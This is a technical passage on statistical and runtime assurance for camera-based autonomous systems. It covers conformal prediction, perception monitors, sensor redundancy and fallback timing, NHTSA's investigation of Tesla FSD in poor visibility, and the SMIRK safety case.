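A confusion matrix estimated from summer data may be wrong in winter. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a guarantee that allows for this. They build a Markov model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The ranges are wide enough to contain the true values with a chosen confidence, 1 − α. A model checker then finds the worst case within these ranges, which gives an upper limit β on the probability of a violation.

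For a new environment, the team collects new runs and uses Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the true error rates there lie within the original ranges. The team can then state with confidence 1 − γ that the vehicle meets its requirement in the new environment with a probability of at least 1 − β.

Suppose the model allows a detector's miss rate to be anywhere between 4 and 6 per cent. An engineer with no prior opinion about the rate draws 500 winter images at random. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 25 of them (5 per cent), the probability that the true winter rate lies within the range is about 69 per cent. If it misses 45, the probability is about 0.3 per cent, and the summer guarantee is almost useless in winter. A wider range would be more likely to contain the winter rate, but it would also raise β, because the worst case would be worse. The check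 can also reject a model because the detector performs better than the model allows, for example with a winter miss rate of 2 per cent.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. It reliably distinguished familiar conditions from altered ones. They haven't shown that it works for a system as complex as TaxiNet. Their model also redraws the environment's random conditions at every time step, so it doesn't represent glare that lasts for a whole approach.

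The new runs are a sample, and all of these proofs depend on a sample. The Markov chain relies on 11,108 images, the contracts on recorded estimates, and the generator on 10,000 views of one stretch of runway. Deriving the assumption from the controller requires no images, but engineers have to test a real network on a sample to find out how often it satisfies the assumption.

A cause of error that affects one image in 10,000 has a 33 per cent chance of being absent from 11,108 independently drawn images. If the images came from only 20 taxiing runs, a cause that affects one run in 100 would have an 82 per cent chance of being absent. If a cause is absent from the images, the confusion matrix does not include the errors it produces, and the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway could be far too low.

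## Statistical guarantees from held-out data

Several of the proofs about whole vehicles need a limit on the perception error, and engineers take that limit from recorded data. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the limit so that new errors exceed it no more often than a set rate. It doesn't use the network's weights or assume anything about how the errors are distributed, but it does assume that the recorded data resemble the data the system receives in use.

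### From 999 errors to a margin

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and an engineer wants a range around each estimate that contains the true distance 90 per cent of the time. The most common version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect n examples with known distances that played no part in training the network. These form the calibration set.
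2. Choose an error score, such as the difference in metres between the estimated and true distance, and calculate it for every example.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where α is the permitted rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. Report every new estimate as a range from q below it to q above it.

With 999 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 2.4 m and the network estimates 30 m, the range runs from 27.6 to 32.4 m. The guarantee is

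P(the true distance lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that any ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. When the new example's score is sorted together with the 999 old ones, it is therefore equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It is no larger than q if it takes one of the first 900, which has a probability of 90 per cent. Ties can only raise this figure. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) stress in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that the result holds whatever algorithm produced the estimates. A bad network gets a wide margin.

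Independent random draws from one source are exchangeable, but consecutive video images are not, so the calibration set should contain only one image from each approach to a pedestrian. After retraining, the engineer has to recalculate all the scores, but can reuse the same images if the developers haven't used them to train or select the new version.

*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes a setting in which each true answer becomes known before the next prediction. The calibration set grows with each answer, and the predictions are still right at the chosen rate. The true distance to a pedestrian is seldom available to a car on the road, so engineers usually calibrate once, before deployment.

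### What one calibration set supports

The 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With a particular set of 999, the true rate usually lies between 88 and 92 per cent and is below 90 per cent almost half the time. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives both a coverage level and the confidence that the calibration set achieves it. To be 95 per cent confident of at least 90 per cent coverage, the engineer would use roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th.

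The difference matters more for rare errors. With α = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 examples, because with fewer the required rank exceeds n and the range is infinite. With exactly 999, q is the largest score among them, and the engineer can be only 63 per cent confident that new errors exceed q at most once in 1,000 cases. For 95 per cent confidence, the calibration set needs 2,995 examples. The zero-failure bound gives the same number because no calibration example exceeds the largest score, so the set amounts to a series of tests without a failure. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows more generally that a split conformal problem reduces to scenario optimisation, a method that draws random situations and allows for a number of outliers among them.

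### Missed objects, box positions and classes

An object detector returns a list of boxes. It can miss an object, misplace its box or report the wrong class, so a single error in metres can't describe everything that may be wrong. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate the confidence threshold, a margin around each box, and a cut-off that determines how many possible classes to list for each box.

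They start from conformal risk control, which replaces "inside or outside the range" with a loss, such as the share of objects in an image that no box fully covers. The method chooses the smallest margin λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration image i, and B is the largest possible loss. Adding B treats the new image as if it had that loss. With 2,500 images, a largest loss of 1 and α = 0.05, the calibration losses can total at most 124.05, an average of 4.96 per cent. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 5 per cent.

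The three settings depend on each other, because the threshold determines which boxes are left to enlarge. If the same calibration images are used to set the threshold and then the margin, the new image is no longer interchangeable with them. Andéol and colleagues solve this by calculating two thresholds. The cautious one includes B and applies to new images. The optimistic one, calculated without B, is used only to calibrate the margins and class lists. They prove that this preserves the guarantee without a second calibration set.

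They tested the method on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They permitted a loss of 2 per cent for the number of boxes and 5 per cent each for position and class. The measured losses stayed below these levels or within about 0.1 percentage points of them. For the detector DETR, the price of the guarantee depended on how the method paired each true object with a box:

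| Pairing by | Side length of enlarged boxes, relative to the original | Classes listed per box |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| A mixture of both | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| Overlap | 29.1 | 46.8 |

Each row shows the best results that Andéol and colleagues found for that pairing. The guarantee still holds when the boxes give little information about an object's class or location, as with a box that lists 44 of COCO's 80 classes or one that is 15 times too long. Even the 1.06 depends on a lenient loss, the average share of each object's area that lies outside its box. When the loss counted every object not covered completely, the best result was 1.58, which makes a box about two and a half times its original area.

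The method also does not limit false boxes. To meet the 2 per cent level, DETR kept 26 boxes per image on average. An emergency brake that reacted to all of them would often brake unnecessarily. Andéol and colleagues tried to control false boxes as well, but their method needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, and the share of correct boxes can rise or fall.

The first step only counts boxes. An image with one pedestrian passes if it has one box, even if that box surrounds a signpost. The second step then has to enlarge the box until it reaches the pedestrian, or incur the loss. Inconsistent labels have a similar effect. Some COCO images are labelled with a box around a whole group of animals as well as a box around each animal. A detector that reports only the individual animals then needs a large margin to cover the group.

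### Calibrating decisions instead of predictions

An error in the estimated distance isn't always dangerous. If the network estimates 30 m and the pedestrian is 35 m away, a range of 27.6 to 32.4 m doesn't contain the true distance, but any speed from which the car can stop within 27.6 m is safe. Bao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, therefore calibrate the set of permitted decisions. Each calibration example's score is the smallest safety margin at which every decision still permitted would have been safe. The score at the usual rank becomes the margin for new scenes, and with probability at least 1 − α, every decision it permits is safe.

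In the distance example, only overestimates now count. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2 m, the ordinary method needs a margin of 3.3 m for α = 0.1, and the new one needs 2.6 m. The ordinary method is safe in 95 per cent of cases, although the engineer asked for only 90, because it also allows for harmless underestimates.

Bao and colleagues found a similar difference in object detection. They used 3,205 COCO images of pedestrians, vehicles and traffic facilities, and a small detector that returns up to 100 boxes per image. The decision was how many boxes to keep, starting with the most confident. A decision counted as safe if at least one kept box had the right class and covered at least 60 per cent of the object. With a target of 90 per cent, the new calibration was safe in 90.0 per cent of cases and kept 12.4 boxes on average, while a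 standard conformal calibration was safe in 95.2 per cent and kept 82.8 boxes.

These rates leave out objects that fill less than 0.1 per cent of the image. For a camera with SMIRK's resolution and a 50° field of view, that would exclude pedestrians more than about 40 m away, although a car at 70 km/h may need to detect them at 78 m.

A guarantee of this kind can also hold without being useful. In a simulated task, a vehicle had to keep a minimum distance from a moving obstacle at every moment. One of the standard calibrations always returned an empty set of manoeuvres. An empty set satisfies the guarantee because it contains no unsafe decision, but it gives the vehicle no manoeuvre to perform.

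### Ninety per cent overall, 14 per cent in fog

Conformal prediction partly establishes how probable a failure is. The engineer chooses α, the rate at which errors may exceed a margin, and the held-out data determine the margin. At α = 0.1 and ten images a second, the error exceeds the margin about once a second on average, so the margin can't serve as the error limit in a perception contract without further evidence.

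The rate is also an average over all conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of images are clear and 5 per cent are foggy, and the range contains the true distance in 94 per cent of clear images but only 14 per cent of foggy ones. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 14 = 90 per cent, the guaranteed rate. Of the 999 calibration images, about 50 are foggy. Errors exceed the margin in about 43 of these and about 57 of the clear images, and the total of about 100 is what α permits. An engineer who checks only the overall rate will not see that the failure region includes most foggy scenes.

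Barber and colleagues call this average "marginal coverage". The stronger property, conditional coverage, would require

P(the true distance lies in the range | the scene is x) ≥ 1 − α for every scene x

According to an earlier result, no useful method can provide this guarantee for every possible distribution of data. If scenes vary continuously, a method that provides it must return ranges of infinite average length for almost every scene. This is because, as with gaps between tests, the data can't rule out a huge error in a scene they don't contain unless we assume something about how smoothly errors change.

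A weaker requirement would be 90 per cent coverage in every group, however defined, that makes up at least 5 per cent of scenes. A crude way to meet it is to calibrate for 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell into one such group, they would affect at most 0.5/5, or 10 per cent, of it. With 999 examples, the margin is then the 995th smallest error instead of the 900th. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Any method that meets the requirement must produce ranges that are, on average, at least 90 per cent as long as the shortest possible ranges with 99.5 per cent overall coverage.

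### Groups, weights and limits on change

Engineers can do better for groups they name in advance. If they calibrate foggy and clear images separately, each group gets its own margin and guarantee. The 50 foggy images are enough for α = 0.1, where the margin is the 46th smallest of their errors. But with so few examples, the true coverage in fog could easily be anywhere from 81 to 97 per cent. For α = 0.01, they would need at least 99 foggy images to get a finite margin. The system also has to recognise fog during operation to apply the right margin. And the guarantee for fog is again an average, so coverage in dense fog may still be poor.

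Groups may overlap. Barber and colleagues give each scene the largest margin of any group it belongs to, but this works only if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. An engineer could require coverage in every sufficiently large group of similar images, measured by the distance between their pixel values. For images of SMIRK's size, which consist of 1,082,880 numbers each, Barber and colleagues' theorem implies that no method can then meaningfully improve on the crude solution with fewer than about 540,000 examples. Groups based on a few scene variables need far less data, but the engineer has to know which variables matter.

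Weighting can correct for a known change in how often conditions occur. If fog becomes four times as common in winter and affects 20 per cent of images, coverage in the example falls to 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 14 = 78 per cent. The engineer can weight the calibration images, as in importance sampling, so that a foggy image counts four times and a clear one 0.84 times. The margin is then the smallest that covers 90 per cent of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new image.

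To do this, the engineer needs to know the winter share of fog, which can be estimated from images without distance labels. Every winter condition also has to occur in the calibration data, because weights can't correct for snowstorms if the data contain none. The errors within each condition must stay the same too, so the weights don't help if the car gets a new camera. Even with correct weights, the guarantee applies only to average coverage, so 99 per cent in clear weather and 54 per cent in fog would satisfy it.

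If the engineer doesn't know what will change but can put an upper limit on how much, they can make a cruder correction. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between calibration and use, coverage can fall by at most 5 points, so calibrating for 95 per cent ensures 90. In the example, the change from 5 to 20 per cent fog is a shift of 15 points, and coverage falls by 12, which is within that limit. To ensure 90 per cent coverage after a shift of 10 points or more, the engineer would have to calibrate for 100 per cent, which gives an infinite margin. The engineer can't get the limit on the shift from the calibration set, because it contains no data from the new conditions.

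### Random sampling in place of a proof

Some researchers use conformal prediction to check networks that are too large for formal proof. Hashemi and colleagues apply it to segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Their guarantee covers all the outputs for an image together, because the chances of error could add up if each pixel had its own guarantee. If each of 360,960 pixels had a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong guarantee, the chance of at least one could be as high as 36 per cent.

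Hashemi and colleagues draw random altered versions of one image from a perturbation set, run the network on them and enclose the outputs in a convex shape. They then run the network on a second random sample, measure how far the new outputs deviate from this shape, and enlarge the shape by a conformal margin. A pixel counts as robust if its class is the same everywhere in the enlarged shape. The method only has to run the network many times, so it works with any architecture. They tested it on street scenes and medical images. An earlier version, which trained a small substitute network and calculated its possible outputs exactly, ran out of time or memory on the larger sets of altered images.

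NNV, a verification tool from the same group, includes a conformal option of this kind alongside its formal methods. NNV's developers note in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that this option scales better to large networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

The two-pixel network from the section on pixel changes shows the difference between an exact maximum and a statistical limit. Its output reaches 0.2 when the first pixel is at its maximum of 0.6, and branch and bound finds this value exactly. If an engineer draws both pixels at random from their permitted ranges and calibrates for 99 per cent coverage, the limit is about 0.196. The output stays below that limit on 99 per cent of random inputs but exceeds it on the remaining 1 per cent.

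Random sampling can miss far more serious errors when images have more pixels. If an error occurs only when 100 particular colour values each move in a particular direction, independent random changes will produce it about once in 10^30 draws. A proof would have to account for that image, but a conformal guarantee at any practical level can hold despite it. This gap is serious for deliberate attacks, and it also matters for glare, which brightens neighbouring pixels together. Independent changes almost never produce that pattern, so an engineer who wants the guarantee to cover glare has to draw random glare patterns instead.

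## Monitors, redundancy and fallback during operation

Search, statistics and proof all leave parts of a failure region unmapped, so engineers also try to limit the harm from failures they didn't find before deployment. They add a runtime monitor, a component that judges during operation whether to trust the perception output. If the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle switches to a fallback, which is a simpler action such as braking to a stop or handing control to the driver. Nobody needs to know where the failure region ends for this to work, but the monitor has to notice the failure and the fallback needs enough time. The risk that remains is

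residual risk = P(perception fails) × P(monitor misses | perception fails)

The second factor is the share of perception failures that the monitor misses. A monitor that misses one failure in 100 reduces the risk a hundredfold.

### Unusual images and actual failures

Many monitors score how much the camera image differs from the training images, as SMIRK's anomaly detector does. Developers often test such a monitor on a collection of unusual images and report the share it flags. That share can be very different from the share of failures it flags. In this invented example, a car has 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, and its detector misses 1 per cent of them:

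| Type of image | Encounters | Pedestrians missed | Share flagged by the monitor | Misses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 5,000 | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| Ordinary | 95,000 | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 292 |

The table shows 708 undetected misses. An engineer who put the second factor at 5 per cent, because the monitor flags 95 per cent of unusual images, would expect only 50. That estimate is too low because most misses happen in ordinary images, and even a monitor that recognised every unusual image would leave 700 undetected. Only about one alarm in 20 coincides with a missed pedestrian.

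To measure the second factor, the engineer needs a random sample of the detector's real failures. If the monitor flags all of 59 independent failures, the zero-failure formula supports a limit of 5 per cent on the share it misses. If the detector fails in 1 per cent of encounters, collecting 59 failures takes about 5,900 random encounters. The product of the two factors is then at most 0.05 per cent. But 5,900 encounters without an unflagged failure would support the same limit directly, so splitting the risk into two factors doesn't save any testing.

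Failures found by a guided search take less effort to collect than failures that occur on the road, but they may be easier or harder for the monitor to detect.

### A limit on learning what is unfamiliar

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a monitor can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They counted a monitor as successful only if it came close to the best available one, whatever unfamiliar inputs turned up later. They proved that no learning algorithm can achieve this in general if unfamiliar inputs may overlap with familiar ones.

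For example, suppose the training images contain fog with densities spread evenly from 0 to 0.03 per metre, and the monitor raises an alarm above some threshold density. If the unfamiliar images have densities from 0.03 to 0.05, the best threshold is 0.03. If they instead come from a new kind of fog with densities from 0.025 to 0.03, a threshold of 0.03 misses all of them, and 0.025 is much better. The training images are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between the two thresholds.

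Fang and colleagues also proved that a monitor of limited complexity, facing an unlimited range of inputs, cannot be guaranteed to learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even when the two do not overlap. They showed that learning is possible under narrower conditions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of monitors is flexible enough. Even without a general guarantee, a monitor can learn to detect particular kinds of unfamiliar image, such as fog, if engineers supply examples.

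### Conditions the vehicle can check for itself

An ODD monitor checks whether the vehicle is still in the conditions engineers designed it for. A car can calculate the sun's height from its clock and position, and compare the road with a map. Neither check uses the vision network, so a fault in the network won't disable them. If tests show that a detector often fails with the sun below 15°, the monitor can end automated driving before the sun gets that low.

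Such a rule will often raise an unnecessary alarm because clouds may be hiding the sun. It will also miss glare from a wet road when the sun is at 25°, unless the engineers included that case. Fog and dust are harder to detect because they can't be worked out from a clock and a map. A car without other suitable sensors has to recognise them from camera images that they have already degraded.

### Monitors that read internal activations

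A monitor can also examine the activations inside the network, the numbers that its layers pass on, as the check on TaxiNet's neurons did.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested activation monitors on robot arms. The arms' main networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A much smaller network reads the main network's activations at each moment and estimates the risk that the task will fail. Unlike the monitors in Fang and colleagues' theorem, it is trained on examples of what it has to detect, because its training runs are labelled as successes or failures. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from successful runs.

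An earlier method, SAFE, trains and calibrates the monitor in the robot's original conditions. SAFECAST adds runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues then tested both methods in changed conditions. Their F1 score combines the share of failures that the monitor flags with the share of its alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect:

| Main network and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
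|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE in every setting, but for π0 on the real robot, both scored lower than a monitor that raises an alarm on every run. That monitor scores well because about 58 per cent of those runs failed, but it would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish a task. The scores are also averages over nine levels of alarm sensitivity, from very low to very high, and an engineer would use only one.

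The results suggest that a monitor becomes more reliable if its developers include the right kinds of change in its data. For a pedestrian detector, that would mean recording drives in low sun, fog and dust before calibrating the monitor. This doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to record. A good pedestrian detector also produces very few failures for training, unlike a robot arm that fails at more than half of its tasks.

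### Checking a landing camera against the shape of the runway

Another kind of monitor checks whether the network's outputs are consistent with one another. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image, and a second program uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. The check has four steps:

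1. The network predicts the image coordinates of each corner, with a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. The program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these predictions, using the runway corners' known real-world locations.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position.
4. It divides each difference between calculated and predicted coordinates by the standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A sum above a set threshold triggers an alarm.

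Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two pieces of information are left for the check. If the errors follow the distributions that the network predicts, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom:

P(sum > c) = e^(−c/2)

A threshold of c = 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm per 1,000 images. The network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. If the true errors are 20 per cent larger than predicted, the sums are 44 per cent larger, and the same threshold gives about eight false alarms per 1,000 images. At 30 images a second, that is one every four seconds instead of one every 33.

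The researchers used a public dataset of landing approaches, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. The network in the monitor tests had a typical error of 0.8 pixels. On ordinary images, the sums closely matched the theoretical distribution. The researchers then simulated a fault in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 m too close to the aircraft. No possible aircraft position fits such a set of corners, and the sums were clearly higher than for the ordinary images.

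This is good evidence that the check detects large errors of that kind. But Valentin and colleagues created the fault artificially, with the same 184 m shift for every image, and they don't give a detection rate for errors the network makes by itself, so the second factor in the residual risk is still unknown. They also cropped every image around the runway before testing, so the tests don't cover cases where the system fails to find the runway.

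The check can completely miss errors that are consistent with each other. If the network shifts all four corners slightly to the left, the result nearly matches the view from an aircraft pointing a little further right. The program finds a position and orientation that fit, the sum stays small, and the monitor accepts a wrong answer. Valentin and colleagues note that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and fails when they are perfectly correlated.

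A pedestrian detector can't use this check because a pedestrian has no known coordinates, but it can use weaker ones. SMIRK rejects detections of pedestrians who appear to be in the air, and a monitor could raise an alarm if a pedestrian disappears between two images. Neither check helps if the detector never finds the pedestrian, because there is no box to examine.

### How often several detectors make the same error

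A second detector on the same scene can find a pedestrian that the first one missed, but the benefit depends on how often both are wrong about the same object. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured this with 2,000 images per camera from the driving simulator CARLA. In one set-up, five different detection networks received the same image. In the other, one network received images from five cameras mounted side by side across 1.2 m.

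They counted missed objects and false boxes as errors and calculated the average share of objects in an image that every version got wrong. The last column below shows what this share would be if every version had the first one's error rate and the errors were independent:

| Versions | Different networks | Different cameras | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% | 3.8% |
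| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% | 0.03% |

With two networks, the shared error rate was about half the first network's error rate. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the second network disagrees with the first would therefore miss about half of the first network's errors. This is still useful, but the monitor would miss only 19 per cent if the two networks' errors were independent. Adding a fifth network reduced the shared error rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

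The choice of networks mattered more than their number. Two networks of different design, FCOS and SSD, were both wrong on 7 per cent of objects. Two versions of YOLO, the family to which SMIRK's detector belongs, were both wrong on 16 per cent, and adding a third version reduced this only to 13 per cent.

The comparison probably exaggerates the overlap for the cameras, because Nagao and Machida judged every camera against the objects as seen from the centre. An object 10 m away appears about 3.4° further to one side from a camera mounted 60 cm off-centre, so a box that is right for that camera can count as an error.

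The percentages in the table are also a best case, because they assume that the system always picks the right version when the networks disagree. In practice it has to follow a rule. Accepting every box that any network reports reduces misses but adds false boxes, while accepting only the boxes that all networks report does the opposite. On a detection-quality scale from 0 to 1, a single network scored 0.52. Four networks scored 0.61 when the system accepted boxes reported by at least half of them, and five scored 0.41 when all of them had to agree.

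All these results come from one simulated town and are averages over all the images. They don't show how often the networks fail together in low sun, when every network receives the same overexposed pixels.

### A second kind of sensor

A radar can detect a car through glare that blinds a camera, so its errors are less likely to coincide with the camera's. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose the camera misses 5 per cent of pedestrians and the radar independently misses 2 per cent. A car that brakes if either sensor detects a pedestrian misses 0.1 per cent. A car that, like SMIRK, needs a detection from both sensors misses 6.9 per cent, more than either sensor alone, but it brakes less often for pedestrians who aren't there.

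Different sensors can still share a cause of failure. A car that brakes when either of two sensors detects a pedestrian might miss 0.1 per cent of pedestrians if the sensors fail independently. If wet snow covers both sensors in another 0.5 per cent of encounters, the car misses 0.6 per cent. The two sensors may also share a power supply, a computer or a program that merges their outputs. An engineer who multiplies the two error rates without checking for such causes will underestimate the risk.

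### How much time the fallback needs

An alarm that comes too late is as bad as none, so the second factor has to include late alarms as well as missing ones. The time available depends on the fallback. This example assumes a car at 70 km/h and a monitor that takes half a second to raise an alarm:

| Fallback | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes hard, at 8 m/s² | 10 m | 24 m | 33 m |
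| The car brakes gently, at 3 m/s² | 10 m | 63 m | 73 m |
| The driver reacts after 3 s and brakes hard | 68 m | 24 m | 92 m |

If glare hides a stationary car and the alarm process begins when the car is 50 m away, only immediate hard braking prevents a collision. But hard braking is also the most dangerous response to a false alarm, because a following driver may not be able to stop. At ten images a second, a monitor with one false alarm per 1,000 images would trigger hard braking 36 times an hour.

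Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious images in a row, but at this speed the vehicle travels nearly two metres further for each additional image. The reduction may also be small, because the cause of a false alarm, like that of a missed pedestrian, can last for several images.

The fallback must also work without the part that has failed. A car whose camera can no longer detect the lane markings can't rely on that camera to pull over to the hard shoulder. It can brake in its lane, although stopping there in fog creates a new danger. An aircraft on approach can climb away and try again if the pilot or autopilot can do this without the landing camera.

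### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on a monitor and a human fallback on public roads. It steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver has to take over if something goes wrong. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system" to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility.

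NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the investigation, described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The investigation has since focused on the monitor. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage on 18 March 2026, says the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The first stage covered 2,410,002.

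The regulator lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is examining six further crashes for a possible connection.

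These findings concern individual crashes, and NHTSA has not concluded from them that FSD has a safety defect. It writes that the data "raise concerns", and its later letter to Tesla refers to an "alleged defect". Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an engineering analysis can lead to a recall or end without a finding of a defect.

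Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. Even if all three count as successes and the nine crashes were a random sample, the update's success rate in such crashes could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent.

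The nine crashes are probably not a representative sample either. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The crashes also cannot be used to work out how often the original monitor missed a failure, because when it warned the driver in time, there was usually no crash to report.

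In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the missing information. It asks how often two versions of the monitor raised correct alarms, raised false ones, missed poor visibility or correctly stayed silent. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, it asks how long the system takes to recognise the obstruction, alert the driver and disengage. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

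In the letter, NHTSA also addresses the trade-off between missed and false alarms by asking what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real problems. It asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

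Tesla has also tried to reduce the first factor, the failure rate of perception itself. In April 2025 it said a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation 11 months later, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or which vehicles had it. Even if Tesla is right about glare, the investigation also concerns fog and airborne dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

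Tesla's 24 answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes and on unnecessary braking. The answers about the monitor's error counts and warning times were still due in August. In October 2026, Digital Trends described the investigation as ongoing. The public may not get to see the figures, since Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's web page were completely redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

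## How standards combine the evidence, and what recalls show

Before a company releases a perception system, someone has to decide whether its tests, statistical limits, proofs and monitors are enough. Engineers set out the reasons for that decision in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument connects each claim to evidence and states the assumptions it needs but can't establish. Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. One small piece of it looks like this:

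| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | SMIRK misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 m |
| Evidence | It missed the pedestrian in 2,927 of 92,592 test images, or 3.2 per cent |
| Argument | The developers had not used these images for training, and a separate team ran the test |
| Assumption | The simulated images represent what the camera will record in use |

Many such pieces support a single top-level claim, that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team built the case by following AMLAS, a University of York procedure that calls for 34 documents, from the description of the ODD to a log of known errors.

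The top claim can fail if any one assumption is wrong. If a case needs ten independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all ten are true. A reviewer therefore learns more by looking for the weakest assumption than by counting documents.

### SMIRK's six numerical requirements

Of SMIRK's two hazards, missing a pedestrian is the more severe, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for a "ghost", the driver can do almost nothing about it. This difference may explain why the limit on false boxes is so much stricter than the limit on misses. The results below are for the detector and the anomaly detector working together:

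| Requirement | Limit | Result in the independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | at most 50 cm | 12.8 cm at worst |
| Images processed per second | at least 10 | 19 at the slowest |

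The team measured processing speed in separate tests of the whole braking system. It concluded that SMIRK meets all six requirements, but the fourth result doesn't support this. Under the requirement as written, 99 per cent of five-image sequences must contain no more than one miss, yet Borg and colleagues used a limit of 97 per cent when they evaluated the results. SMIRK achieved 97.7 per cent, so it met the looser limit but not the original one. Only this requirement deals with repeated misses, which are the most likely to delay braking.

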